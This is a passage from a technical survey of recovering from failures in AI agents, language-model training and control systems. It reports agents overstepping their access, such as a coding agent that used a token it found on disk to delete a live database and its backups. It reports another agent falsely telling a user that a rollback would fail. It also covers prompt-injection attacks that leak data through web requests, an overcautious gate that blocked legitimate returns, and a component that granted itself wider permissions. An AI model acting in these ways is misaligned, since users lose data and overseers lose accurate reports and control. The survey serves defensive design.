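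In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made a model's failures more common during training by starting it partway through wrong solutions. They took 2,147 problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model got right at least 121 times out of 128, and collected one wrong solution to each. They cut each one at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there.

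Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems from the beginning gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, harder problems gave 44.0%. Cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3%, almost as good as finding the best place to cut, and it doesn't require testing each possible cut.

The trained model was also better at recovering from a wrong start. On 131 problems, Kim and colleagues gave models the first 30% of a wrong solution. The original model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.3%, and the trained model's from 53.4% to 46.9%. But the trained model benefited less from the first 30% of a correct solution, reaching 65.5% compared with 70.3% for the original. It had evidently become more likely to abandon the reasoning it was given, whether or not that reasoning was sound.

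### Checking text before releasing it

A streaming service can avoid some of these repairs by checking each piece of text before sending it. Kang, Chen and Li (2026) designed *C-SafeGen* for this purpose. It divides an answer into *claims*, passages that each make a complete point, and detects the end of a claim from the model's probability of producing a full stop or a line break. A safety classifier then scores the text. If the risk is too high, the software deletes the latest claim and generates another, while keeping the stored computations for the earlier ones.

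Checking each piece saves work, as in the three-step calculation. If an answer has ten claims and each passes with probability 0.8, a generator that replaces only the failed claims writes about 12.5 claims on average, compared with about 93 if it writes complete answers until one passes.

The method assumes that one bad claim makes the whole answer bad, even if it is corrected later. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that, under this assumption, their procedure produces the same mix of answers as writing complete answers and discarding the unsafe ones.

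The assumption isn't enough, because retrying one claim at a time distorts the mix of answers, just as a grammar mask does. Suppose harmless opening claims A and B are equally likely, and the next claim is safe 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Half of C-SafeGen's answers begin with A, but only 10% would if we generated complete answers and discarded the unsafe ones.

If no safe claim can follow A, retrying will never work. Retrying also fails when the decoder always takes the most likely token, because the decoder writes the same rejected claim each time. After too many wasted steps, C-SafeGen adds noise to the model's stored computations to vary the text. But it doesn't revisit claims it has already approved, so it can't recover when one of them leaves no safe way to continue.

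Software can use a limit on retries to decide when to go back further. Suppose that half the places where a generator gets stuck are dead ends, and that a new attempt succeeds 30% of the time at the rest. After eight failures in a row, which is also the limit in Self-Step Rejection, there is about a 95% chance that the place is a dead end. Deleting an earlier claim is then a better choice than making a ninth attempt.

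More rounds of redirection don't necessarily help. When Jeon and colleagues ran UPTURN for up to three rounds, the first round produced most of the improvement. Later rounds added nothing if the software kept a new solution only when the classifier scored it higher. If it always kept the new solution, Qwen3-4B continued to improve, but Qwen3-8B got slightly worse after the second round.

This deletion has to happen before the text reaches anyone, so Sel and colleagues hold back a small amount of it in a buffer. If a service produces 50 tokens per second and holds back 100, the reader sees everything two seconds late. A command to delete the last 60 tokens arrives in time, but if it covers 150, the reader has already seen the first 50. A longer buffer catches more mistakes but adds a delay that users will notice, particularly in spoken conversation.

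The same limit applies to an agent's tool calls: deleting a payment command helps only until the payment service receives it.

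## Undoing an agent's actions and choosing where to resume

Software can always cut an agent's context (the text in the model's input) back to an earlier point, but a command's effects on the outside world are harder to reverse. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that no improvement in planning can unsend an email, so an agent's past actions limit how far it can still change course.

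One of their test cases is an agent that is organising an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue. Suppose the agent has done four things by then:

| Action so far | What the new plan requires |
|---|---|
| Read three restaurants' menus | Nothing |
| Saved a seating plan in a private file | Delete the file |
| Emailed invitations to the dinner | Send a correction |
| Paid a restaurant a non-refundable deposit | Nothing will bring the money back |

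Deleting the file is *restoration*, which returns the affected part of the world to exactly its earlier state. The correction is *compensation*, because the guests have still read the wrong invitation. The deposit is *irreversible*, because the agent can neither restore the earlier state nor offset the loss at an acceptable cost.

An irreversible action doesn't always lead to a dead end. The barbecue can still go ahead if the budget can cover the lost deposit. If the user had stuck with the dinner, paying the deposit would have been a necessary step towards it.

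### What exact restoration takes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the complete earlier state.
2. Whoever has to undo the change can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets all three conditions. An audit log may record a customer's old access rights, which meets the first condition, but the agent may have no authority to reinstate them. Taking down a published home address fails the third condition if anyone has read it.

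The same action can meet the conditions in one setting and fail them in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. The browsers ran under different test setups, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. A rule that treats closing a tab as reversible would be right or wrong depending on what the user was typing into.

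Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. In one controlled test, an agent made a mistaken edit to one paragraph of a file, and a simulated colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the agent's snapshot of the whole file removed both edits. A program that restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the earlier, current and restored versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program also stopped and left the file unchanged.

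Undoing an agent's action in a database or code repository can also remove work that someone else added later. If an agent creates a table by mistake and someone adds a row to it, deleting the table erases the row, yet the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. In Git, a system that records versions of code, Waghmare and Sufi had a contributor save a change after the agent's. Going back one version then removed the contributor's change from the branch and kept the agent's.

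A test that only compares the restored state with the starting state would count the erased paragraph and the erased row as successes. The right target is often the present state without the mistake, a state that may never have existed before.

### Compensating in reverse order

When restoration is impossible, software can plan its compensation in advance. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the standard method, the *saga*, for databases in 1987. An ordinary database transaction is all-or-nothing, so if any part fails, the system cancels the whole transaction. That works for operations lasting a fraction of a second, but a transaction that stays open for hours can block everyone else who needs the same data. A saga instead splits the work into short transactions, T₁, T₂ and so on, which take effect one by one. Each has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the saga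 fails after step j, the system has run, in order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, but then can't find a hire car. It cancels the hotel for free and the flight for a $50 fee. The traveller is now $50 poorer, so the saga hasn't restored the starting state. Someone else may also have seen that the flight was full before the cancellation and travelled another way.

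When later steps depend on earlier ones, an agent has to undo them in reverse order. If it opens an account and then pays money into it, it has to withdraw the money before it can close the account. The order of the original steps matters too. An agent that has to buy a non-refundable ticket should, if possible, confirm everything else first, and waiting may also bring information that changes the decision. A compensating step can itself fail, for instance because a hotel's website is down, and then somebody has to retry it or step in.

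*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that apply this approach to language-model agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions as it builds the plan. STRATUS keeps a stack of its past actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a repair to a cloud service makes matters worse.

### Changing course partway through

A saga reverses everything, which is wasteful if the user has only changed one detail. Zhai and colleagues' *Revision Absorber* looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It cuts the agent's context back to just before that action, then undoes the later actions that are reversible and compensates for those that are compensable. The agent makes a new plan from that point.

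Zhai and colleagues prove that this cut-off point has the lowest cost, provided that going further back never reduces the cost. But the proof compares only strategies that discard everything after a single point. Suppose the agent books an indoor restaurant, then orders flowers and hires a band. The switch to a barbecue conflicts only with the restaurant, but the rule also cancels the flowers and the band, which costs more than cancelling the restaurant alone.

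The experiments used simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs per method. Another language model graded the results, and the token counts include the tokens used for grading.

| Response to the change | Quality (1 to 5) | Actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
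| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continued with the new request added | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The Revision Absorber did about as well as starting again and discarded far fewer actions, but it used more tokens, so it is most useful when actions are expensive or annoying to repeat, such as sending invitations. On average it discarded less than one action per run. This suggests that little useful work came after the conflict, so the experiments provide little evidence about cases like the flowers and the band.

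Zhai and colleagues also propose judging a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of its available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. They claim that if the ratio is ρ, a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. That doesn't follow, because agents don't use all their tools equally often. An agent with one tool for reading web pages and one for making payments has a ratio of 0.5, but it might read 50 pages and make one payment. The formula predicts at least 25 actions that are hard or impossible to undo, but the payment is the only one.

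### Rating tools before an agent uses them

The Revision Absorber needs information about which actions it can reverse. In *Reversibility Classes*, Waghmare and Sufi rated the reversibility of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. They also suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each tool.

| Class | If the call succeeds | Tools | Suggested policy |
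|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside changes | 333 | Act |
| R1 | Exact restoration is possible | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensation has a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | The effect is irreversible, or outsiders receive information | 115 | Never act alone |

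Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4. A tool's most serious effect determines its class, and an unknown tool goes into R4 by default. Some ratings also depend on how the agent uses the tool, since previewing a file edit, for example, is safer than making it.

The ratings are drafts, and their accuracy is uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 of them a rating. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, though the match rate for the whole registry may be quite different because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Of the 73 ratings that differed, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The number of sampled tools rated R1 fell from 31 in the registry to two in the review. Part of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, which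 are the second and third conditions for exact restoration.

Tool servers can already label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels can't express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into Reversibility Classes and were able to compare them with the registry for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 of those tools, and for 61 the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval.

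To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the success could be linked to a particular action.

| When the software asks for approval | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 runs without attacks |
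|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| By Reversibility Class, tracking what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more attacks than the read/write rule for only nine more requests. It caught all 11 because of how it treats web requests. An agent that has seen private data can leak it to an attacker by including it in the address of a page it fetches. The rule therefore treats a web request as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18, so the rule's finer grading of other actions caught no additional attacks.

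The approval burden is also heavy. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that had completed their tasks would have finished without an approval request, so about 85% would have needed at least one. The replay can't show whether users would have refused the attacks or approved them out of habit.

### Searching for an inverse first

POLAR puts the question more directly. Before an agent changes anything, the software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, and it blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one. It relies on a table, written by hand, that pairs tools with their inverses. Each step of the undo sequence gets a score:

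- An exact inverse scores the author's confidence in the table entry, up to 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, gets the same score if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores the confidence multiplied by (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible action or an external side effect scores 0.

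POLAR compares the lowest score in the sequence with a threshold of 0.80. If the confidence is 0.95, a compensating action with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855, and the agent may go ahead. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks the call. POLAR never tests the undo sequence, so a mistake in the table can let through an action that nobody can reverse.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three industries. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Weaker models often improved on airline tasks. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times, although a customer may want to return an item.

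Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the usable inverses, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may make so many bad changes that blocking most of them helps.

Most useful tasks include at least one irreversible step, so a gate that blocks every such step can stop an agent from finishing them. The lack of an inverse is therefore a good reason to check an action more carefully, but not to forbid it.

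### Pairing a checkpoint with a next step

After a failure, the agent has to choose both a place to resume and something to do there. Zhang and Liu combine the two choices in one rule. If b is a saved state and r is a recovery action, the agent may continue only with a pair from the set

{(b, r) : current evidence supports reusing b, and the policy allows r from b}

If the set is empty, the agent has to stop or ask for help.

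Whether a checkpoint is a good place to resume depends on what the agent does next, so labelling checkpoints "good" or "bad" isn't enough. Suppose an agent prepares an invoice, gets it approved, and sends a payment, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The agent can return to the checkpoint with the approved invoice to correct the delivery address, but it shouldn't repeat the payment from there, because the first attempt may have gone through.

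A retry is harmless if the action is *idempotent*, meaning doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a spending limit to $500 is idempotent, but paying $500 usually isn't. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that change nothing. Many payment services make retries safe by accepting a unique reference number and ignoring any repeat of it. The agent must reuse the original number when it retries, so the software has to store that number where a rollback won't erase it. Zhang and Liu's design keeps such a record, listing every attempt and its effects, outside the state that the system restores.

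Zhang and Liu compared their rule with one that always restores the newest checkpoint. In 24 cases, four scripted and 20 with documents written by a language model, the newest version had failed a check or lost its approval, but an older version was still approved. The simpler rule chose the newest version every time, and Zhang and Liu's rule never did. Later repairs fixed the problems, so every final document passed, and someone who inspected only the finished work would have seen no difference between the rules.

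This result follows from how Zhang and Liu built the test, and it doesn't show that starting from a rejected version is harmful. Doing so may still be unwise, because a rejected draft can contain faults that the checks miss. In the model-written cases, the checks matched exact strings, such as a required heading.

The benefit of having checkpoints at all is easier to measure. When a task failed at its eighth step, an agent that restarted from the beginning needed 16 step attempts to complete eight steps, while one that resumed from a checkpoint needed nine.

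Another set of 18 cases tested whether the software would stop when it should. The cases were in groups of three that began with identical data. In one case the agent had to continue, in another the evidence for its checkpoint had expired, and in the third an earlier action might already have had an external effect. The software made the right choice in all 36 runs, under policies that Zhang and Liu supplied.

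They also attacked their own system by replacing the component that requests actions with one that granted itself wider permissions. When the checker took its copy of the policy from this component, it approved the run. When it used a copy saved beforehand, it detected the change, but only after the action had taken effect, and it didn't undo the action.

### Rewinding the files and the context together

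In the *AgentRewind* experiments, the agent chooses which checkpoint to return to. The system saves a checkpoint whenever the model makes a decision. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it sees a list of earlier checkpoints, picks one, and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and context to that checkpoint and adds the note.

A repair to Astropy, a software library for astronomers, shows why the choice matters. An agent had to fix the library, then generate a catalogue without altering six deliberately broken test files. GPT-5.4 mini fixed the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The experiment followed three ways of recovering:

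- An agent that kept going made new broken files. They failed to open, as they should, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run met nine of the ten requirements.
- An agent that restarted from the beginning got the original files back but lost its repairs each time. After 26 restarts it had met eight requirements.
- An agent that rewound to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs and recovered the files. It met all ten.

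On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The table shows the results of removing one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Files and context restored, no note | 51.2% |

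Rewinding only the context was much worse than never rewinding. The agent then has no memory of its later changes, but the files still contain them. Leaving out the note was also worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

Letting an agent rewind can make an otherwise unrecoverable position recoverable. One experiment took 50 failed runs and continued each from an exact copy of its final state. Agents that could only go forward completed four of the tasks, while agents that could rewind completed 15.

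The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established test that other researchers designed. Rewinding raised the success rate there from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting with notes from earlier attempts lowered it to 70.8%. The AgentRewind team created the other 82 tasks itself, by rewriting existing problems so that one requirement could interfere with another. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository and also rescue colleagues' lost work. Removing the passwords first permanently destroys that work. An agent that can rewind has an obvious advantage in tasks like this, although each task can also be solved without rewinding.

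In the 82 tasks, a checking program also told the agent which requirement it had failed, but an agent writing a report for a client would often have to notice the failure itself. AgentRewind restores only files in its workspace, so it can't reverse an email or a change to an outside database. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback the rarest capability.

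### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work.

The data had been recoverable all along. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, the loss could have become permanent. Trying the restoration, or asking the company that holds the backups, is a more reliable way to find out whether something is reversible than asking the agent.

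Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's experiments can't reach customers' data. Its current guide, *Data recovery*, warns that restoring a backup replaces the present data, which only Replit's support staff can then recover. As with the file snapshot, anything people added after the backup is missing from the restored database.

The second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in a single call to Railway, the cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

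Railway's own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains why such a small action did so much damage. The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send the deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface. A person who deleted the same data on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent through the interface took effect at once. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee had told another customer, after a deletion on 13 April, that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. Whether the same action could be undone therefore depended on the route the agent used.

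The backups didn't help PocketOS because the command that deleted its data could also delete them. A saved copy meets the first condition for restoration only if it survives the action it is meant to undo. Railway later recovered the data, which the news aggregator Particle News attributes to off-site disaster backups. PocketOS couldn't reach those copies itself, so in Waghmare and Sufi's terms the deletion was in R3, where recovery depends on someone else.

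Railway has since made deletions through the interface reversible for 48 hours too (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Because the company changed what the command does, this helps even if the agent's judgment doesn't improve, as long as somebody notices the deletion within that time.

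## Recovery in vehicles, aircraft and walking robots

A pilot can't undo a dive, just as an AI agent can't unsend an email. But engineers know how aircraft move well enough for an onboard computer to calculate whether a pull-up would still clear the ground. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used such calculations to take over the controls from pilots who were about to crash.

### The parts of a safety filter

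A *safety filter* sits between a machine's controls and whoever or whatever is operating it, such as a pilot or a neural network. It has three parts:

- The *monitor* predicts where the next action would lead.
- The *fallback policy* is a recovery manoeuvre that engineers have prepared in advance, such as braking hard.
- The *switching rule* determines when the fallback takes over.

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the machine safe forever. The filter allows an action only if the next state is in R, and otherwise runs the fallback. A machine that starts in R then never leaves it, because allowed actions and fallback steps both lead to states in R. This argument doesn't depend on what proposes the actions, so it holds for an untrained neural network as well as for an expert driver.

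R is usually smaller than the viability kernel, because the best possible driver can recover from some states that the fallback cannot. The toy car at speed 4 needs 6 units of road to stop. If the fallback takes one step to engage the brakes, the car travels 4 units before it starts braking, so it needs 10. A filter with this fallback has to act when 10 units of road remain, although a better driver could wait until 6. Acting even earlier would also be safe, but would take control away unnecessarily.

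A good fallback isn't enough if the detector that triggers it only catches immediate danger. Suppose the detector triggers only when the proposed action would cause a crash on the next step. A car coasting at speed 4 starts at a distance of 10 from a wall and moves to 6, then to 2, where the detector triggers. The fallback brakes at once, but the car still moves forward by 3 and hits the wall. The detector and the brakes both worked correctly, but the car needed to start braking by the time it reached 6.

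*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) compared a collision classifier with a learned barrier on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach past a cylinder. The classifier judged each position separately, so a position that passed could lead straight into the cylinder on the next step. The barrier limits how much safety margin the arm may lose in one step. With the barrier, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions of the classifier. Part of the gain may instead arise because the classifier's output hardly changes far from an obstacle, which gives the planner little guidance there.

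When the cylinder's size and position varied at random, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0%. Ravula and Ramesh trained the barrier on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles, and the barrier's corrections moved the arm into states that such a planner rarely reaches.

### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists call this type of dead end an *inevitable collision state*, which Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined in 2003 as a state from which every possible trajectory ends in a collision. A car between two converging lorries may be in such a state even with a metre of clear road on either side. Removing all these states from the collision-free ones leaves the viability kernel.

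Aircraft can also reach a point where no later reaction can prevent a crash. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, this happens to some pilots who fly into a box canyon, or start a manoeuvre too low or too slowly.

A planner can't check every trajectory, but one evasive manoeuvre that works is enough to prove that a collision is avoidable. The planner can therefore try a few, such as braking and swerving to either side, and treat the state as lost if none works. It may treat a recoverable state as lost this way, but that error is on the safe side.

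When obstacles move, a proof that a manoeuvre is safe is only as reliable as the prediction of where they will go. The manoeuvre must also end somewhere safe, and even a parked car can be hit by another vehicle. Some planners are therefore designed to guarantee only that the robot will already have stopped if a collision happens.

### Where a falling robot should put its foot

A car stops by braking, but a walking robot stops by putting a foot in the right place. Jerry Pratt and colleagues named this place the *capture point* in 2006. In the simplest model, all the robot's mass stays at a constant height h and the robot stands on one point-sized foot. The capture point is then at

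x + v / √(g/h)

where x is the horizontal position of the mass, v is its velocity and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with its mass 1 m above the ground, √(g/h) is about 3.13 per second, so the capture point is about 0.16 m ahead of the mass. If the robot puts its foot exactly there, it slows down as it moves over the foot and comes to rest above it. If the foot lands short of that point, the robot topples forwards over it.

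The robot has to step quickly because the capture point is moving away from its foot. In this model, gravity accelerates the mass away from the foot in proportion to the horizontal distance between them, so the distance from the foot to the capture point grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.22 seconds at this height.

Suppose a push sets the robot moving at 0.5 m/s while its center of mass is directly above its foot. It needs 0.4 seconds to swing the other leg forward, and its longest step is 0.5 m. By the time the leg is ready, the capture point is 0.56 m ahead of the standing foot, just out of reach. The robot steps as far as it can, which leaves the capture point 0.06 m ahead of the new foot. After another 0.4 seconds that distance has grown to 0.21 m, which is still within reach, so a second step can stop the robot.

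The same calculation gives the fastest push that this robot can survive:

| Steps allowed | Highest speed from which it can stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 m/s |
| 2 | 0.58 m/s |
| 3 | 0.61 m/s |
| Any number | 0.63 m/s |

In 2012, Twan Koolen, Pratt and others developed this idea into a theory of *capturability*. A state is N-step capturable if the robot can stop within N steps without falling. The set of N-step capturable states is a capture basin, and N corresponds to the pass number in the recursion that grows a basin from its target. In the example, a robot moving at 0.7 m/s is still upright but will fall no matter how many steps it takes.

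Capturability is useful partly because engineers don't have to consider every way a robot could keep walking forever. In the example, the robot can stop within three steps from about 98% of the speeds from which it can stop at all. Real robots have other options, such as pushing with the ankle or swinging their arms, but the capture point may lie over a hole.

### Pulling up before the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration. This type of accident causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

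The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a safety filter. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the recovery would barely clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (five times the normal force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot.

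Projecting the recovery takes an aircraft's speed, dive angle and roll into account together, which a simple altitude alarm can't do. An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. If it holds that speed, a 5-G pull-up that starts immediately uses about 134 m. If the aircraft is upside down and takes a second to roll upright, it needs at least another 100 m. An alarm set at 100 m would sound too late in either case, yet it would also sound throughout a harmless level flight at 90 m.

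Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help if the pilot is unconscious. They also gave so many false alarms that pilots quickly learned to ignore them, as Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*.

To find out how late a takeover must come to avoid annoying pilots, the developers of Auto GCAS had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting *nuisance budget*, the time from when pilots would first accept a takeover to the last moment when the strongest possible recovery would still clear the ground. A filter that acts in that time can save the aircraft and keep the pilot's trust.

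The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and they probably would if it kept interrupting their attack runs. In its first rescue, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing run "at the very last possible second", according to Air Force Magazine.

The first requirement can also mean not acting. The FAA VAIL Project explains that the system disables itself if it can't verify the sensor readings of the aircraft's orientation, because a pull-up based on the wrong orientation could fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot is then unprotected until the readings are trustworthy again.

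More accurate path predictions can reduce the conflict between protection and nuisance because they allow a smaller safety buffer. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010 to increase protection and reduce nuisance.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives slightly lower figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher count when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also about to fit it to the Super Hornet and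 the Growler, according to Aviation Week.

This is strong evidence that the filter works outside a laboratory, though counting each rescue requires judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. The count also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal that refers to past accidents, so it isn't a success rate from service.

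Public figures on unwanted activations are scarcer. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few unwanted activations of an experimental version for light aircraft over 53 flights and 61.3 hours. Even if there had been none, the true rate could, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as one every 20 hours, which would be far too many for a private pilot.

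Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively. This would violate the switching rule's assumption that they fly as they did before.

### Learning which states are recoverable from fixed data

Researchers train neural networks to approximate the kernel or the filter when no one can write down the physics or the state has too many variables for a grid. Some of the mathematical guarantees still hold, but usually under new conditions.

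Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the machine doesn't have to crash during training. For each pass of the deletion recursion, a network estimates how likely the recorded behaviour was to move from a given state, without a violation, to a state that survived the previous pass. MoViL deletes states with an estimate below 0.1. But if a recording shows that the machine stayed safe for k steps from a state, MoViL keeps that state through the first k passes, whatever the network's estimate.

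The learned set provably contains no dead ends if the dynamics are deterministic and the network's errors are small enough everywhere. Suppose no estimate is off by more than 0.05. A state with no safe way forward has a true probability of 0, so its estimate is at most 0.05 and the method deletes it. A state from which the recorded behaviour stays within the safe set at least 15% of the time gets an estimate of at least 0.10, so the method keeps it. But if the only safe action is one that the recorded drivers rarely took, the method may delete a recoverable state.

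The condition about chance also matters, because a state whose next step is safe one time in five by luck can pass the threshold even though nobody could rely on it.

In a test with a simulated car that could steer around a round obstacle but couldn't slow down, the method learned from 200,000 recorded steps. It wrongly accepted 0.42% of the unrecoverable states (those outside the kernel) and wrongly rejected 0.62% of the recoverable ones. An earlier method, FISOR, was less accurate overall because it rejected 5.5% of the recoverable states, but it accepted none of the unrecoverable ones, which may well make it the better choice for a safety filter.

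MoViL and GSCO, one of the six methods compared with it, were the only ones to meet the safety limit on all 17 simulated driving and robot tasks. On a scale where 1 is the limit, MoViL's average penalty for breaking safety rules was 0.04 on one group of tasks and 0.03 on the other, while GSCO's was 0.07 and 0.15. The limit allows an average penalty of 10 per run, so a method can meet it even if the machine sometimes breaks a rule.

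The proof covers the learned set but not the complete filter. Nobody can check the size of the network's errors at every state. If a proposed action fails the safety test, the filter considers ten candidates and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, whether or not it passes the test. The argument for safety filters requires a fallback that works from the current state, but this fallback is not guaranteed to work.

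### Staying where the model is reliable

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains a filter inside a learned simulation of the machine, where crashes do no damage. Because the simulation may be wrong about situations the machine has never encountered, the method, Dyna-SAuR, uses several neural networks to predict each next state and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that the predictions are unreliable. During training, the filter gets the same penalty for entering an uncertain region as for crashing.

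The filter makes the smallest change that brings an action within its limits, rather than switching to a separate fallback. Suppose a cart can push left or right with a force between −1 and 1, and the filter currently requires at least 0.3. If the controller proposes 0.6, the cart applies it unchanged, but if it proposes −0.2, the cart applies 0.3 instead. The machine then gathers real data while the filter protects it. This data improves the simulation, so the next filter can allow more actions.

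The two tests used a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal, and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods it was compared with. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. These counts exclude the initial data that every method received. Dyna-SAuR scored as well as or better than the two other methods designed for safety, but a method with no safety mechanism scored higher on both tasks.

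Because random disturbances can be any size, the filter is designed only for probabilistic viability over a limited time. Any guarantee carries over to the real machine only where the simulation is accurate. Filter training stops when the average simulated run no longer gets longer, which doesn't prove that the filter works. For the walker, performance soon stopped improving, which suggests that the method has trouble expanding the known region when there are many variables.

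### Keeping several safe actions available

The cliff experiments in *Viability of Future Actions* rewarded agents for keeping their choices random, and the agents moved away from the edge. The mathematics explains why. The method maximizes

(total reward) + α × (total entropy)

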